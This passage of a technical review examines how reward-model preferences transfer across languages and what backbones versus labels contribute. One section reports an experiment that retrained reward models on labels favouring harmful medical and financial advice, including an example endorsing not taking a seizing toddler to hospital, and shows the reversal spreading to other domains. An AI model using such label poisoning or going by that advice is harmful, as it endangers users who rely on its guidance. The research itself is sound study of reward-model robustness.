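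A formula from Razin and colleagues shows why this would produce transfer. Suppose that training adjusts only the reward head. One training step on an English pair then changes the score of any other response in proportion to the dot product of its hidden state and the English arrow. Applying this to both responses in a Korean pair gives

change in Korean margin = η · p · (d_ko · d_en) = η · p · |d_ko| · |d_en| · cos θ

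Here η is the learning rate, p is the probability of the wrong order for the English pair under the current scores, and θ is the angle between the two arrows. Each English pair increases the Korean margin if the angle is below 90°, leaves it unchanged at 90° and reduces it above 90°. Offsets shared by both responses in a pair cancel, so transfer needs consistent ranking within each language but not comparable scores between languages, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

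The table shows what happens as the angle grows, assuming that w points along the English arrow, the arrows are equally long and the average English margin is 2. Real pairs also differ in topic, tone and length, so in the last column the margins vary around their average with a standard deviation of 2.

| Angle | Average Korean margin | Probability for a pair with that margin | Korean pairs ranked correctly |
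|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.00 | 0.88 | 84% |
| 30° | 1.73 | 0.85 | 81% |
| 60° | 1.00 | 0.73 | 69% |
| 80° | 0.35 | 0.59 | 57% |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 120° | −1.00 | 0.27 | 31% |

A 30° angle between the two directions lowers the reward model's accuracy by only 3 points, and at 60° the model still does much better than guessing. So transfer can succeed even when the directions are far from identical.

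The same calculation can estimate the angle between directions from a model's accuracy. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the English-trained Llama-3.2-3B reward model ranked 90.0% of pairs correctly in English, 79.3% in Spanish and 70.2% in Chinese. If a difference in direction were the only cause of the drop, the angles would be about 50° for Spanish and 66° for Chinese. The real angles are probably smaller, because translation errors also lower accuracy. But even 66° would be strong evidence of sharing, because two unrelated directions in a space with 3,000 dimensions are nearly always within about 3° of perpendicular.

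### Do multilingual models share concepts?

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that a language model converts text from any language into a shared space, does most of its computation there, and converts the result back near the end.

One study ran 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences through four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A sentence's hidden state was closer to that of its translation than to those of unrelated sentences, especially in the middle layers. This was true of Llama-2 and Llama-3, trained mostly on English; Baichuan-2, trained mostly on Chinese; and BLOOM, trained on a more balanced mixture. Shared representations therefore don't seem to require a dominant language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) tested this more directly by training models on different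 proportions of English, and also found shared representations without a dominant language.

A dominant language affects what the shared space looks like. The logit lens applies a model's final word-prediction step to a hidden state from an earlier layer. When Llama-3 processed Chinese text, the logit lens gave the English translation of the next word a higher probability than the Chinese word from about layer 17 until layer 31. In Baichuan-2, English text instead passed through a space closer to Chinese.

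Even so, similar hidden states for translations do not fully support the hypothesis. Two answers to the same question are far more alike than two unrelated sentences, so a model could place each answer near its translation and still lose the small difference that makes one answer better.

A steering experiment by Wu, Yu and colleagues comes closer to testing a direction. They subtracted Llama-3's hidden state for "Bad" from its hidden state for "Good" and added the result, or its reverse, while the model continued 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts. The direction from the English words shifted the sentiment of the continuations about as well as directions from the equivalent Spanish or Chinese words, usually with little loss of fluency. So at least one evaluative direction works across languages. But this direction concerns sentiment, which is different from answer quality, since a good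 answer about a famine need not be cheerful.

Anthropic reported similar sharing in a commercial model in March 2025. It used circuit tracing, which follows the intermediate steps a model takes from prompt to response, and found features common to English, French and Chinese. Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, notes that the model was Claude 3.5 Haiku and that the same prompt in three languages used similar circuits.

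The sharing extends to program code. After a comma in a Python list, the representations in Llama-2's middle layers were closer to the English word "and" than to the next item in the list. Wu, Yu and colleagues also used the English words "start" and "end" to steer how the model completed calls to Python's range function. At the strongest setting, 67% of 159 calls that had only an end point gained a starting point. Such overlap could help explain why mathematical reward models can judge programs, but it doesn't guarantee transfer, since mathematical reward models were nearly useless in law.

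#### Where the reward head sits

The reward head normally takes its input from the last layer, where the languages separate again. In Llama-3, the Chinese word overtakes its English translation just before the end of the network. *Tracing Multilingual Representations* also found that changing a small set of language features in the final layers was enough to change a model's output language.

Placing the reward head on the last layer may do little harm if the model stores a text's language in features separate from its content, since the language features would only add an offset to the score. Preference training can also change the last layers, which no longer have to produce words. Researchers could test whether the middle layers are a better place for the head by attaching reward heads at different depths of the same backbone and comparing their accuracy in other languages.

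### English preferences that lowered toxicity in 17 languages

The most detailed evidence on how a preference carries over comes from policies rather than reward models. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained several multilingual models with DPO on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a harmless continuation of the same text. They gave the models prompts in 17 languages that were likely to elicit toxic text, and sampled 25 short continuations per prompt. The table shows how often Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier, classified at least one of the 25 as toxic.

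| Model | Before | After English DPO |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama2 (7B) | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama3 (8B) | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 (8B) | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, probably because Li, Yong and Bach trained them with small adapters, which update under 2% of the parameters. Training also made the continuations less predictable to another language model, a sign of lower fluency, and made the larger models' continuations less varied.

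To explain the transfer, they looked at the feed-forward part of each layer, whose output is a weighted sum:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Each activation a_j is large when the hidden state resembles a stored key vector. The model then multiplies the corresponding value vector v_j by a_j and adds the result to the hidden state, which makes certain words more likely. Some value vectors promoted toxic words in several languages, and toxic prompts in different languages activated the same keys. DPO reduced those activations. If English and Spanish insults both depend on activation a₇, English training that cuts a₇ from 2 to 0.5 also removes three-quarters of its contribution in Spanish.

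This mechanism should work less well where a model represents two languages differently. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech, and Li, Yong and Bach suggest that the model's representations of these languages are less aligned with English. Across language pairs, transfer correlated strongly with bilingual sentence retrieval, a test of how well a model's hidden states match sentences to their translations. *GRPO Beyond English* found a related pattern in reinforcement learning on reasoning, with strong transfer among most languages but weaker transfer to Swahili and Telugu.

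Toxicity is an unusually favourable case for transfer, because much of it lies in particular words and topics that a model can detect in any language. Li, Yong and Bach cite earlier studies in which training a model to refuse malicious instructions transferred poorly, even to Chinese. Refusal depends on the user's intent as well as the words, and a model may represent intent less uniformly across languages. A preference for helpfulness could transfer well, like toxicity, or poorly, like refusal.

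### What preference training does to the hidden states

Of the researchers covered here, only Hong and colleagues compared the insides of reward models trained in different languages. They use this comparison as evidence that English training changes the hidden states least.

They took texts from Belebele, a reading-comprehension dataset, in English, Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. For each text they stacked the five final hidden states into a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how much the five vectors extend in each independent direction. Their measure is the largest value's share of the total:

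share = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄ + σ₅)

For five vectors of equal length, the share is 0.20 if they are all perpendicular to each other, 0.63 if every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.9, and 1 if they are identical. A higher share therefore means the model represents the five translations more similarly.

On both 3B backbones, the English-trained reward model's representations stayed closest to those of the original chat model. The Korean-trained model's representations moved furthest and became more uniform, and the changes were larger on Llama than on Qwen. The accuracy results fit this pattern reasonably well. Averaged over the five test languages, the Korean-trained Qwen model scored 72.2%, nearly 3 points below the next-lowest Qwen model. On Llama, the Korean- and Chinese-trained models tied for last at about 71%. English training had a larger advantage on Llama, where the other languages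 had changed the representations more.

But this is a correlation across ten reward models on two backbones, and poor translations, such as noisy Korean data, could both lower accuracy and force larger changes to the backbone. The analysis also leaves out the 7B models, where the Spanish-trained model did slightly better on average than the English-trained one. Measuring the share on those models would be a good test of the explanation.

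If training adds the same long vector to every hidden state, the share rises, but every score shifts by the same amount and no ranking changes. For example, adding a vector of length 3 to each of five perpendicular vectors of length 1 raises the share from 0.20 to 0.63 if the added vector is perpendicular to all five. A high share can therefore mean that the model has lost distinctions, or only that it has gained a large component that doesn't affect the ranking.

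#### The lengths of the word vectors

Hong and colleagues also argue that the original representations are worth preserving. Their evidence is the length of the vectors that a model stores for its tokens, which tends to reflect how often the tokens appeared in pretraining. In OLMo-1B and SmolLM-1.7B, which were trained mainly on English, the lengths for English tokens were distributed differently from those for other languages, especially Korean and Chinese. In Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the distributions were similar for all five languages.

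This suggests that the two multilingual backbones had enough training in each language to process it well. It is much weaker evidence that they represent quality in the same way, because two vectors of the same length can point in opposite directions.

Some results also suggest that reward models are less consistent across languages than Hong and colleagues' account implies. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found that scores on cultural questions were often inconsistent between prompt languages. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was most consistent with Chinese prompts, while reward models built on Llama and Gemma were most consistent with English ones. The paper tentatively attributes this to the languages most common in each backbone's pretraining data. But offsets alone can make scores disagree, so the finding doesn't rule out a shared direction.

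### Should the languages be kept apart or drawn together?

Hong and colleagues link good transfer to keeping the languages' representations distinct, but DIAL improved transfer by making English and target-language representations more alike. Both findings can be right, because languages can differ in ways that don't affect quality.

Suppose each hidden state has one entry for quality and one for language, and the score equals the quality entry. The better English response starts at (1, 2) and the worse one at (−1, 2). The table shows two ways to make the Korean responses more like the English ones. Both also set the language entry to zero for English.

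| Change | Korean, better | Korean, worse | Korean margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, −2) | (−1, −2) | 2 |
| Remove the language difference | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 2 |
| Also lose most of the Korean quality difference | (0.1, 0) | (−0.1, 0) | 0.2 |

For the better response and its translation, the singular-value share rises from 0.67 to 1 after either change, so the measure can't distinguish a harmless merging of languages from a loss of information the reward head needs. DIAL may have merged the languages while its preference loss preserved the quality difference, at least in English. Ordinary training on noisy translations has no such matching objective and could have merged the languages by discarding useful distinctions.

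The table also shows that removing a pure language offset gains nothing, since the Korean margin was already 2, so DIAL's improvement of about 4 points must have come from something else. DIAL may have turned the target language's quality direction towards the English one, or stopped the reward model from relying on features that matter only in English. Either would mean the directions were not fully aligned to begin with. This reconciliation is untested, because nobody has reported the singular-value share for a DIAL-trained model or the effect of matching on Hong and colleagues' backbones.

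### Why does a reward head depend less on particular words?

If preferences transfer through hidden states, a reward model that scores those states directly should have an advantage over a DPO-trained policy's implicit reward, which depends on the probabilities of particular words. Razin and colleagues proved this for a simple case where each response is a single token and training leaves the hidden states unchanged.

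A language model stores one vector of output weights for each token in its vocabulary, and the token's probability depends on the dot product of that vector with the prompt's hidden state. Training an implicit reward model to prefer "yes" to "no" changes the vectors for "yes" and "no". The vectors for "oui" and "non" don't change, so the difference between their rewards remains zero. The model therefore scores 50% on every pair of unseen tokens, however good its hidden states are.

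A reward head that has learned to score "yes" highly will also score "oui" highly, even if it never saw "oui" in training, as long as the hidden states after the two words are similar. By the theorem, the trained head will eventually rank an unseen pair correctly whenever the direction that best separates the training pairs also ranks it correctly. This is the shared-direction hypothesis again, and the backbone determines whether it holds.

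Razin and colleagues also found evidence against a rival explanation, that implicit reward models do worse because they have to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They trained both kinds of model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit model ranked 99.3% of new pairs of responses correctly, and the explicit model, which has a reward head, ranked 98.0% correctly. But the implicit model could not generate a single correct route, so a model can learn to judge responses without learning to write them.

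#### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

Razin and colleagues' tests on paraphrases and translations were more realistic. The reward models learned from 2,000 English chat preferences and were tested on 200 other pairs. GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated only the responses, so the prompts stayed in English. The table shows average accuracy (%) over the six backbones, and includes results on mathematics and code.

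| Test | Reward head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original English responses | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Paraphrased responses | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| French responses | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| Spanish responses | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 |

The models with a reward head were more accurate than the implicit models on every version of the chat responses, but translation narrowed their lead from 10.6 points to 2.9 in French and 5.0 in Spanish. In French, the reward-head models kept 58% of their original advantage over guessing, while the implicit models kept 79%. After paraphrasing, the reward-head models kept more of their advantage (74%) than the implicit models did (54%).

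Dependence on particular words explains the paraphrase results better than the translation results. The reward heads may lead in French largely because they had learned the English preferences better. Pairing an English prompt with a French response is also unusual, and might disturb the hidden state in ways that a fully French conversation would not. With only 200 test pairs, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

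On mathematics and code, the implicit models did as well or better. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. They also trained reward heads on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, and these models ranked 97.1% of new RewardMATH pairs correctly but only 48.7% of the English chat pairs. Models with the same backbones had reached 75.2% after chat training. The backbones could evidently represent what makes a chat reply better, but the reward head did not learn to use that information from the mathematics labels.

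The theorem assumes fixed hidden states, so it does not contradict Li, Yong and Bach's finding that DPO on English text changed what their models wrote in 16 other languages. They trained either the whole network or adapters in every layer, which could reduce activations that several languages share and so affect words that never appeared in the English data. An implicit reward can transfer this way even though its output weights are tied to particular tokens.

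### The missing test

None of these studies measures the angle between preference directions in different languages inside a reward model, and no published study appears to have done so. The closest evidence comes from Clymer and colleagues, who used a method called Mass Mean Shift to derive a direction from English preference pairs. That direction ranked Spanish responses clearly better than chance. The method used the activations of an ordinary language model without changing the model, so the Spanish preference was already at least partly aligned with the English one. The experiment covered only one language pair and one old model, and it didn't compute a separate Spanish direction for comparison.

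Researchers could use existing tools to test more fully whether the same features separate better from worse responses in each language. *SparseRM* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find directions related to preferences, then trains a small reward model on how far each response's representation extends along them. *SteerRM* builds pairs of responses that differ only in format, finds the features whose activations differ within each pair, and suppresses them. Either method could be applied to translated pairs and the resulting features compared across languages.

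A simpler version needs only the average direction from worse to better responses in each language, computed on the same translated pairs. Because of sampling error, even two halves of the English pairs would give slightly different directions. The angle between those two directions would be a realistic minimum for the English–Korean angle. If the hypothesis is right, an English-trained reward model should rank responses more accurately in languages with smaller angles to English.

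Even a small angle would not prove that the reward model uses the shared direction. Researchers could test this by removing the English direction from the hidden states of Korean responses and scoring them again. Korean accuracy should fall towards 50% if the reward model relies on that direction, and much less if it relies on something else. Removing random directions of the same size would show how much any such change lowers accuracy.

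## How much do the preference labels decide, and how much the pretrained model?

The backbone seems to determine which distinctions a reward model can easily draw, while the preference labels determine which of those distinctions affect the score and whether they raise or lower it. Where the labels give little guidance, the scores reflect the backbone's biases. Two experiments from 2026 support this view. One trained different backbones on the same labels, and the other reversed the labels on the same backbone. Both used English text, so they are only indirect evidence about transfer between languages.

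### Love or freedom?

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with ones built on Google's Gemma. They used exhaustive token search, a method from their earlier work. The reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as a response to a question that one word can answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In the earlier work, a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences.

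Ten public reward models scored agency and communion words from a psychological dictionary as answers to 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. Agency words concern individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion words concern relationships ("friends", "love").

For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models, which ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The group averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If the values were normally distributed, a random draw from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

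The Llama-based models favor agency only relative to the Gemma-based models. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Llama-based models had on average 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words.

Comparing these ten models doesn't isolate the backbone's effect, because the models also differ in size and preference data. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion.

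#### Tracing the difference to pretraining

Christian and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities that the language models themselves, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, assign to the same words as answers. They found the same split in both the instruction-tuned versions and the pretrained versions, which had no instruction or preference tuning.

They also treated the difference between the two models as an implicit reward, as DPO does. The plain log-ratio is unsuitable here because its extreme values come from tokens that neither model would ever output, so they weighted it by the average probability:

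score = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

Here p is a token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. If p is 0.4 and q is 0.1, the score is −0.35. If p is 10⁻⁶ and q is 10⁻¹², the log-ratio is ten times as large, but the score is only −0.000007.

Of the roughly 85,500 tokens in both vocabularies, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored lowest, apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

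#### How much preference data closes the gap?

In a controlled test, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. They repeated the token search after every 1,000 training steps. With 77,000 Skywork preferences, the difference between the two models was largest at the first check and narrowed over the next few. It stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training but did not disappear.

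In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, roughly 100,000 pairs were needed to mitigate the difference between the Llama and Gemma reward models. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma one, and it still differed from the Llama model at the largest data size. Public Llama- and Gemma-based reward models from another developer still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preferences, but their training deliberately preserves the backbone's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its leanings.

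A newly added reward head encodes no preferences before training, so the labels must contribute even to the early difference. Perhaps training on chat preferences finds a direction for good responses, and "love" lies further along it in Gemma than in Llama. Few comparisons in a chat dataset bear on whether love is greater than freedom, so the labels do little to correct this. Two developers could then train on the same English preferences, one starting from Gemma and the other from Llama, and get reward models whose scores in Korean reflect different values.

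*RewardBench 2* reports a related effect. Across 977 prompts, reward models ranked responses from their own backbone slightly higher than other reward models did.

### Which judgments follow the labels?

Single words are an unusual test, because the labels hardly cover them. For ordinary responses, *RewardBench 2* gives results for two chat backbones (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B), each trained on two preference datasets. The Tülu dataset has 270,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4o, and the Skywork dataset has 80,000 from existing collections. The table shows accuracy (%) for the best run of each backbone and dataset combination. In these categories the model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing gives 25%.

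| Backbone and data | Factuality | Exact instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Tülu data | 75.4 | 45.0 | 63.9 | 86.7 | 76.2 |
| Llama, Skywork data | 62.5 | 38.1 | 66.7 | 92.0 | 92.3 |
| Qwen, Tülu data | 69.1 | 31.9 | 64.5 | 78.4 | 76.0 |
| Qwen, Skywork data | 60.6 | 31.9 | 71.6 | 83.6 | 83.4 |

Changing the dataset moved accuracy on factuality and staying on topic by 11 to 12 points on average, while changing the backbone moved it by 4 to 5. The backbone mattered more for following exact instructions, such as ending every sentence with an emoji (10 points, against 3 for the dataset), and for safety (8 against 5).

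The results for mathematics are less clear. The dataset matters slightly more than the backbone in the table, but with both datasets combined, the Qwen model scored 71.6%, higher than even a 70-billion-parameter Llama model (69.9%). These figures are only a rough guide because the datasets differ in size as well as in their labels. They do show that how much the labels matter relative to the backbone depends on what the reward model has to judge.

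### What happens when the labels favour harm?

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, kept the backbone fixed and reversed the labels. They took two reward models, the Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, and trained each further on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice in which the label always favoured the harmful answer. In one pair, a parent asks what to do after a two-year-old's first seizure. The preferred answer says there is usually no need to rush to hospital, and the rejected one says a doctor must see the child that day.

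The test had 799 new advice pairs in eight domains, including law, sports and home repairs. A second test used open-ended questions, such as what the model would wish for. Before the extra training, both reward models preferred the sound answer in all the advice pairs and in about 99% of the open-ended ones. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which they preferred the harmful answer after the training.

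| Reward model | Trained on | Same domain | Seven other domains | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Medical | 99.0 | 86.0 | 17 |
| Llama | Financial | 100.0 | 97.3 | 37 |
| Qwen | Medical | 100.0 | 90.3 | 24 |
| Qwen | Financial | 100.0 | 95.1 | 51 |

The paper gives two overall figures for the Llama model trained on financial advice, 97.6% and 95.5%. The results by domain are the same in both places and add up to 780 of 799 pairs, or 97.6%. The lower figure implies 763 pairs, which is 17 fewer. The paper's total for the seven other domains, 94.9%, is also 17 pairs lower than their individual results add up to, so it and the 95.5% figure may be left over from another run. Puri and Prakash don't explain the difference, and the table above uses the results by domain.

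#### Ruling out simpler causes

Further training alone did not cause the reversal. As a control, Puri and Prakash trained models on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was labelled as preferred. The Llama model then scored the harmful answer higher in 9.5% of the advice pairs, and the Qwen model did so in 7.3%. When they trained all of the Llama model's weights instead of small adapters, the control's figure rose to 19.4%, still far below the 92.6% for harmful medical labels.

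The control is imperfect because its preferred answers were 29% longer and had 37% more hedging words. The harmful answers in the test also hedged more than the sound ones, which may account for part of the 9.5%.

Length and hedging can't explain the main result, though. In the harmful training data, the preferred answers were 6 to 9% shorter than the rejected ones and hedged about as much. Half of the preferred answers urged a harmful action and half discouraged a necessary one, so a rule like "prefer the answer that recommends doing something" would not fit the labels. The users stated no opinion that an answer could agree with to please them, and a different language model wrote the test pairs. A reassuring tone may still have contributed to the result, since the harmful answers were more reassuring. But the polite answers in the control were warm too, and training on them seldom led to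 a preference for harm.

#### How broad was the reversal?

The reward models learned a preference broader than bad medical advice but narrower than harm in general. On the open-ended test, the Qwen model trained on financial advice preferred the harmful answer at least 98% of the time for the questions about a husband and making a quick buck, but only 13% for one about historical figures. The first two questions are closer to the requests for advice in the training data.

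On the safety section of *RewardBench 2*, the Llama model's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 89.8% after financial training and to 85.3% after medical training, which is a real loss but far from a reversal.

The same data had less effect on language models. Puri and Prakash used it to train the chat models that the two reward models were built on, and counted each model as preferring the answer to which it gave the higher average probability per token. The Llama chat model preferred the harmful answer 24.8% of the time before training, 66.8–71.2% after DPO, and 54.2–56.1% after ordinary supervised training. For Qwen, the rate rose from 22.5% to at most 47.4%.

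These figures aren't strictly comparable with the reward models' results, because a chat model's probabilities also depend on wording. But before the new training, the chat models' probabilities separated sound from harmful advice only about three-quarters of the time, while the reward models' scores separated them every time. The reward models' sharper distinction may be easier to reverse as a whole.

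### A small rotation at the scored token

The score w · h depends on the lengths of the reward head's weights w and the last token's hidden state h, and on the angle α between them:

score = |w| · |h| · cos α

The extra training barely changed the lengths |h| and |w| and turned the reward head by less than half a degree, so almost all of the change was in the angle α of the hidden states. The table gives the average angles for the Llama model and the scores calculated from them, using |h| of about 145 and |w| of about 1.

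| Training | Angle, sound | Angle, harmful | Score, sound | Score, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9° | 92.8° | 30.1 | −7.0 |
| Politeness control | 89.9° | 91.1° | 0.1 | −2.9 |
| Harmful medical advice | 90.0° | 89.0° | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Harmful financial advice | 90.3° | 88.9° | −0.8 | 2.8 |

All three kinds of training narrowed the gap between the two groups of answers from 15° to between 1° and 1.4°, which Puri and Prakash call compression. Only the harmful labels also reversed the order of the groups. This happened after the compression, when a rotation of a few degrees was enough to reverse them. After 10 of the 63 training steps, the gap between the angles had already shrunk by 70%, but the Llama models still preferred the sound answer in 92 to 97% of pairs.

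When the labels are reversed, compressing the scores lowers the training loss. A pair that the model ranks in the wrong order by 37 points has a loss of about 37, and shrinking the gap to zero cuts the loss to 0.69. But the politeness control compressed the scores nearly as much, even though its pairs started only about 1 point apart on average, so this is probably not the only cause of the compression. Puri and Prakash note that they haven't shown that compression is necessary for a reversal.

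The labels mainly changed how the distinction between sound and harmful advice affected the score, while the backbone apparently kept most of the distinction itself. At the last token, the angle between the sound and harmful hidden states fell from 27.6° to about 4°. Averaged over all the tokens in the response, it fell only from 28.9° to about 22°.

### A distinction that the labels did not define

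None of the 1,000 medical pairs contained legal advice, yet training on them reversed the Llama model's preference in 97% of the legal pairs. Suppose the reward model represented the soundness of medical and legal advice separately:

score = a · (medical soundness) + b · (legal soundness)

Medical labels would then make a negative and leave b unchanged. If the model instead represents soundness in general, a single weight applies to both subjects, so reversing it for one reverses it for the other. The results fit this second account much better. The labels determined which side of the distinction should score higher, but something else must have determined that the distinction covered law, sports and home repairs. Preference directions shared between languages would work the same way.

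If a developer swaps the labels in every pair and changes the sign of every score, the Bradley–Terry loss stays exactly the same. A reward model that can learn a distinction can therefore also learn its reverse, so the informative result is how broad the reversal is.

Labels can also choose between distinctions, as when a few replaced examples changed the outcome of one GENIES probe.

### Did earlier tuning supply the distinction?

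The inference has a serious gap because the "something else" need not be pretraining. The two reward models that Puri and Prakash started from had already been trained on 26 million preference pairs. That training could have taught them a general distinction between sound and harmful advice, which the 1,000 new labels then reversed.

The same problem affects most experiments on transfer. Hong and colleagues, for example, built their English reward models on chat models that developers had already tuned to follow instructions and produce answers people like. When an English reward model ranks Korean responses well, that earlier tuning may be part of the reason. Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from chat models, but they found the same leanings in the pretrained versions.

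One way to estimate the effect is to train reward models on the same preferences, starting from different training stages of one backbone. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, used a small preference dataset and tested on RewardBench. *RewardBench 2* used the combined Tülu and Skywork data and its own test, which is harder than RewardBench. Both included Tülu 3, an openly documented chat model whose developers released a version after each stage of tuning. The table shows average accuracy (%).

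| Starting model, all from Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench, small dataset | RewardBench 2, combined dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 72.9 | 64.9 |
| Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 84.2 | 68.2 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| Tülu 3 after reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.2 | 72.8 |

Earlier tuning clearly helps, but a reward model can learn a good deal without it. In ordinary chat, the reward model built on the pretrained-only backbone was almost as accurate as the one built on the chat model (93.9% against 95.3%). The pretrained-only version was far behind on safety (64.7% against 84.6%), and on harder chat it scored 53.7%, close to guessing. Pretraining gives a model many examples of clear and muddled writing, but when to refuse a request is partly a convention that developers have to teach.

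Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers without seeing any comparisons, mattered most. Later preference tuning and reinforcement learning lowered accuracy in Ahrabian and colleagues' experiments and hardly changed it in the other set. Earlier preference labels therefore don't seem to be the main source of the gain. But somebody chose or wrote the example answers, so supervised fine-tuning also reflects judgments about what makes a good answer.

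Neither comparison tested transfer to another language. Wu and colleagues did so in a summarization experiment using mT5-XL, which Google trained on multilingual web text without instruction tuning. Reward models trained on ratings in one language still improved summaries in most of the others, and earlier preference labels can't explain that result. The improvements were modest, though, and judging a summary is less demanding than judging answers to any request.

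Preference labels matter most where the pretrained model doesn't apply the right standard on its own. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) tested whether generative reward models could predict which of two responses people preferred on privacy grounds. Without training, the models were 43 to 52% accurate, which the paper describes as near chance. Training on human labels added 29 to 34 percentage points in every model family. Yet an untrained model was the strongest source of rewards when given people's annotations for the prompt in question. It could evidently use the standard once the annotations supplied it, so its low accuracy without them doesn't mean that it lacked the relevant concepts.

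M-RewardBench translates RewardBench's prompts and keeps its English labels. According to *RewardBench 2*, the Skywork developers selected their preference data to produce high scores on existing benchmarks. A high score on the Korean version can therefore show that a reward model applies the same English standard in Korean, but not whether the model learned that standard from pretraining or from preference labels that resemble the test's.

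### What would each explanation predict?

A preference that carries over still has three possible explanations. The backbone may have learned the relevant concept in pretraining, earlier tuning may have supplied it, or both settings may share a surface cue. The table lists results that would help distinguish them.

| Test | Concept from pretraining | Concept from earlier tuning | Surface cue |
|---|---|---|---|
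| Train a pretrained-only backbone on medical pairs and test it on legal ones | Well above 50% | Near 50% | Above 50% only where the cue still favours the better answer |
| Train pretrained-only and chat versions of a backbone on the same English labels and test both in Korean | Similar transfer | Much better transfer from the chat version | Similar transfer if the cue is the same |
| Test on pairs where the cue favours the worse response | Above 50% | Above 50% | Below 50% |
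| Look for the preference in the pretrained model's probabilities | Already present | Absent until tuning | Present only if the cue makes text more probable |

Existing results cover parts of this table. The results for agency and communion words on the last test favour pretraining, but they concern a narrow set of values. The third test distinguishes a concept from a cue, but it doesn't show whether the concept came from the preference labels or the pretrained model. Puri and Prakash came close to running the first test, but their models had already been through preference training.

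Running the first test properly would require only the existing 1,000 medical pairs, a pretrained-only backbone and a new reward head. The labels can favour the sound answers, because reversing them adds nothing to the test. Translating the test pairs into Korean would also test transfer between languages. The explanations could also be true together, in which case the pretrained-only model would transfer to some degree and the chat version would do better. The difference between them would indicate how much the earlier tuning contributed.
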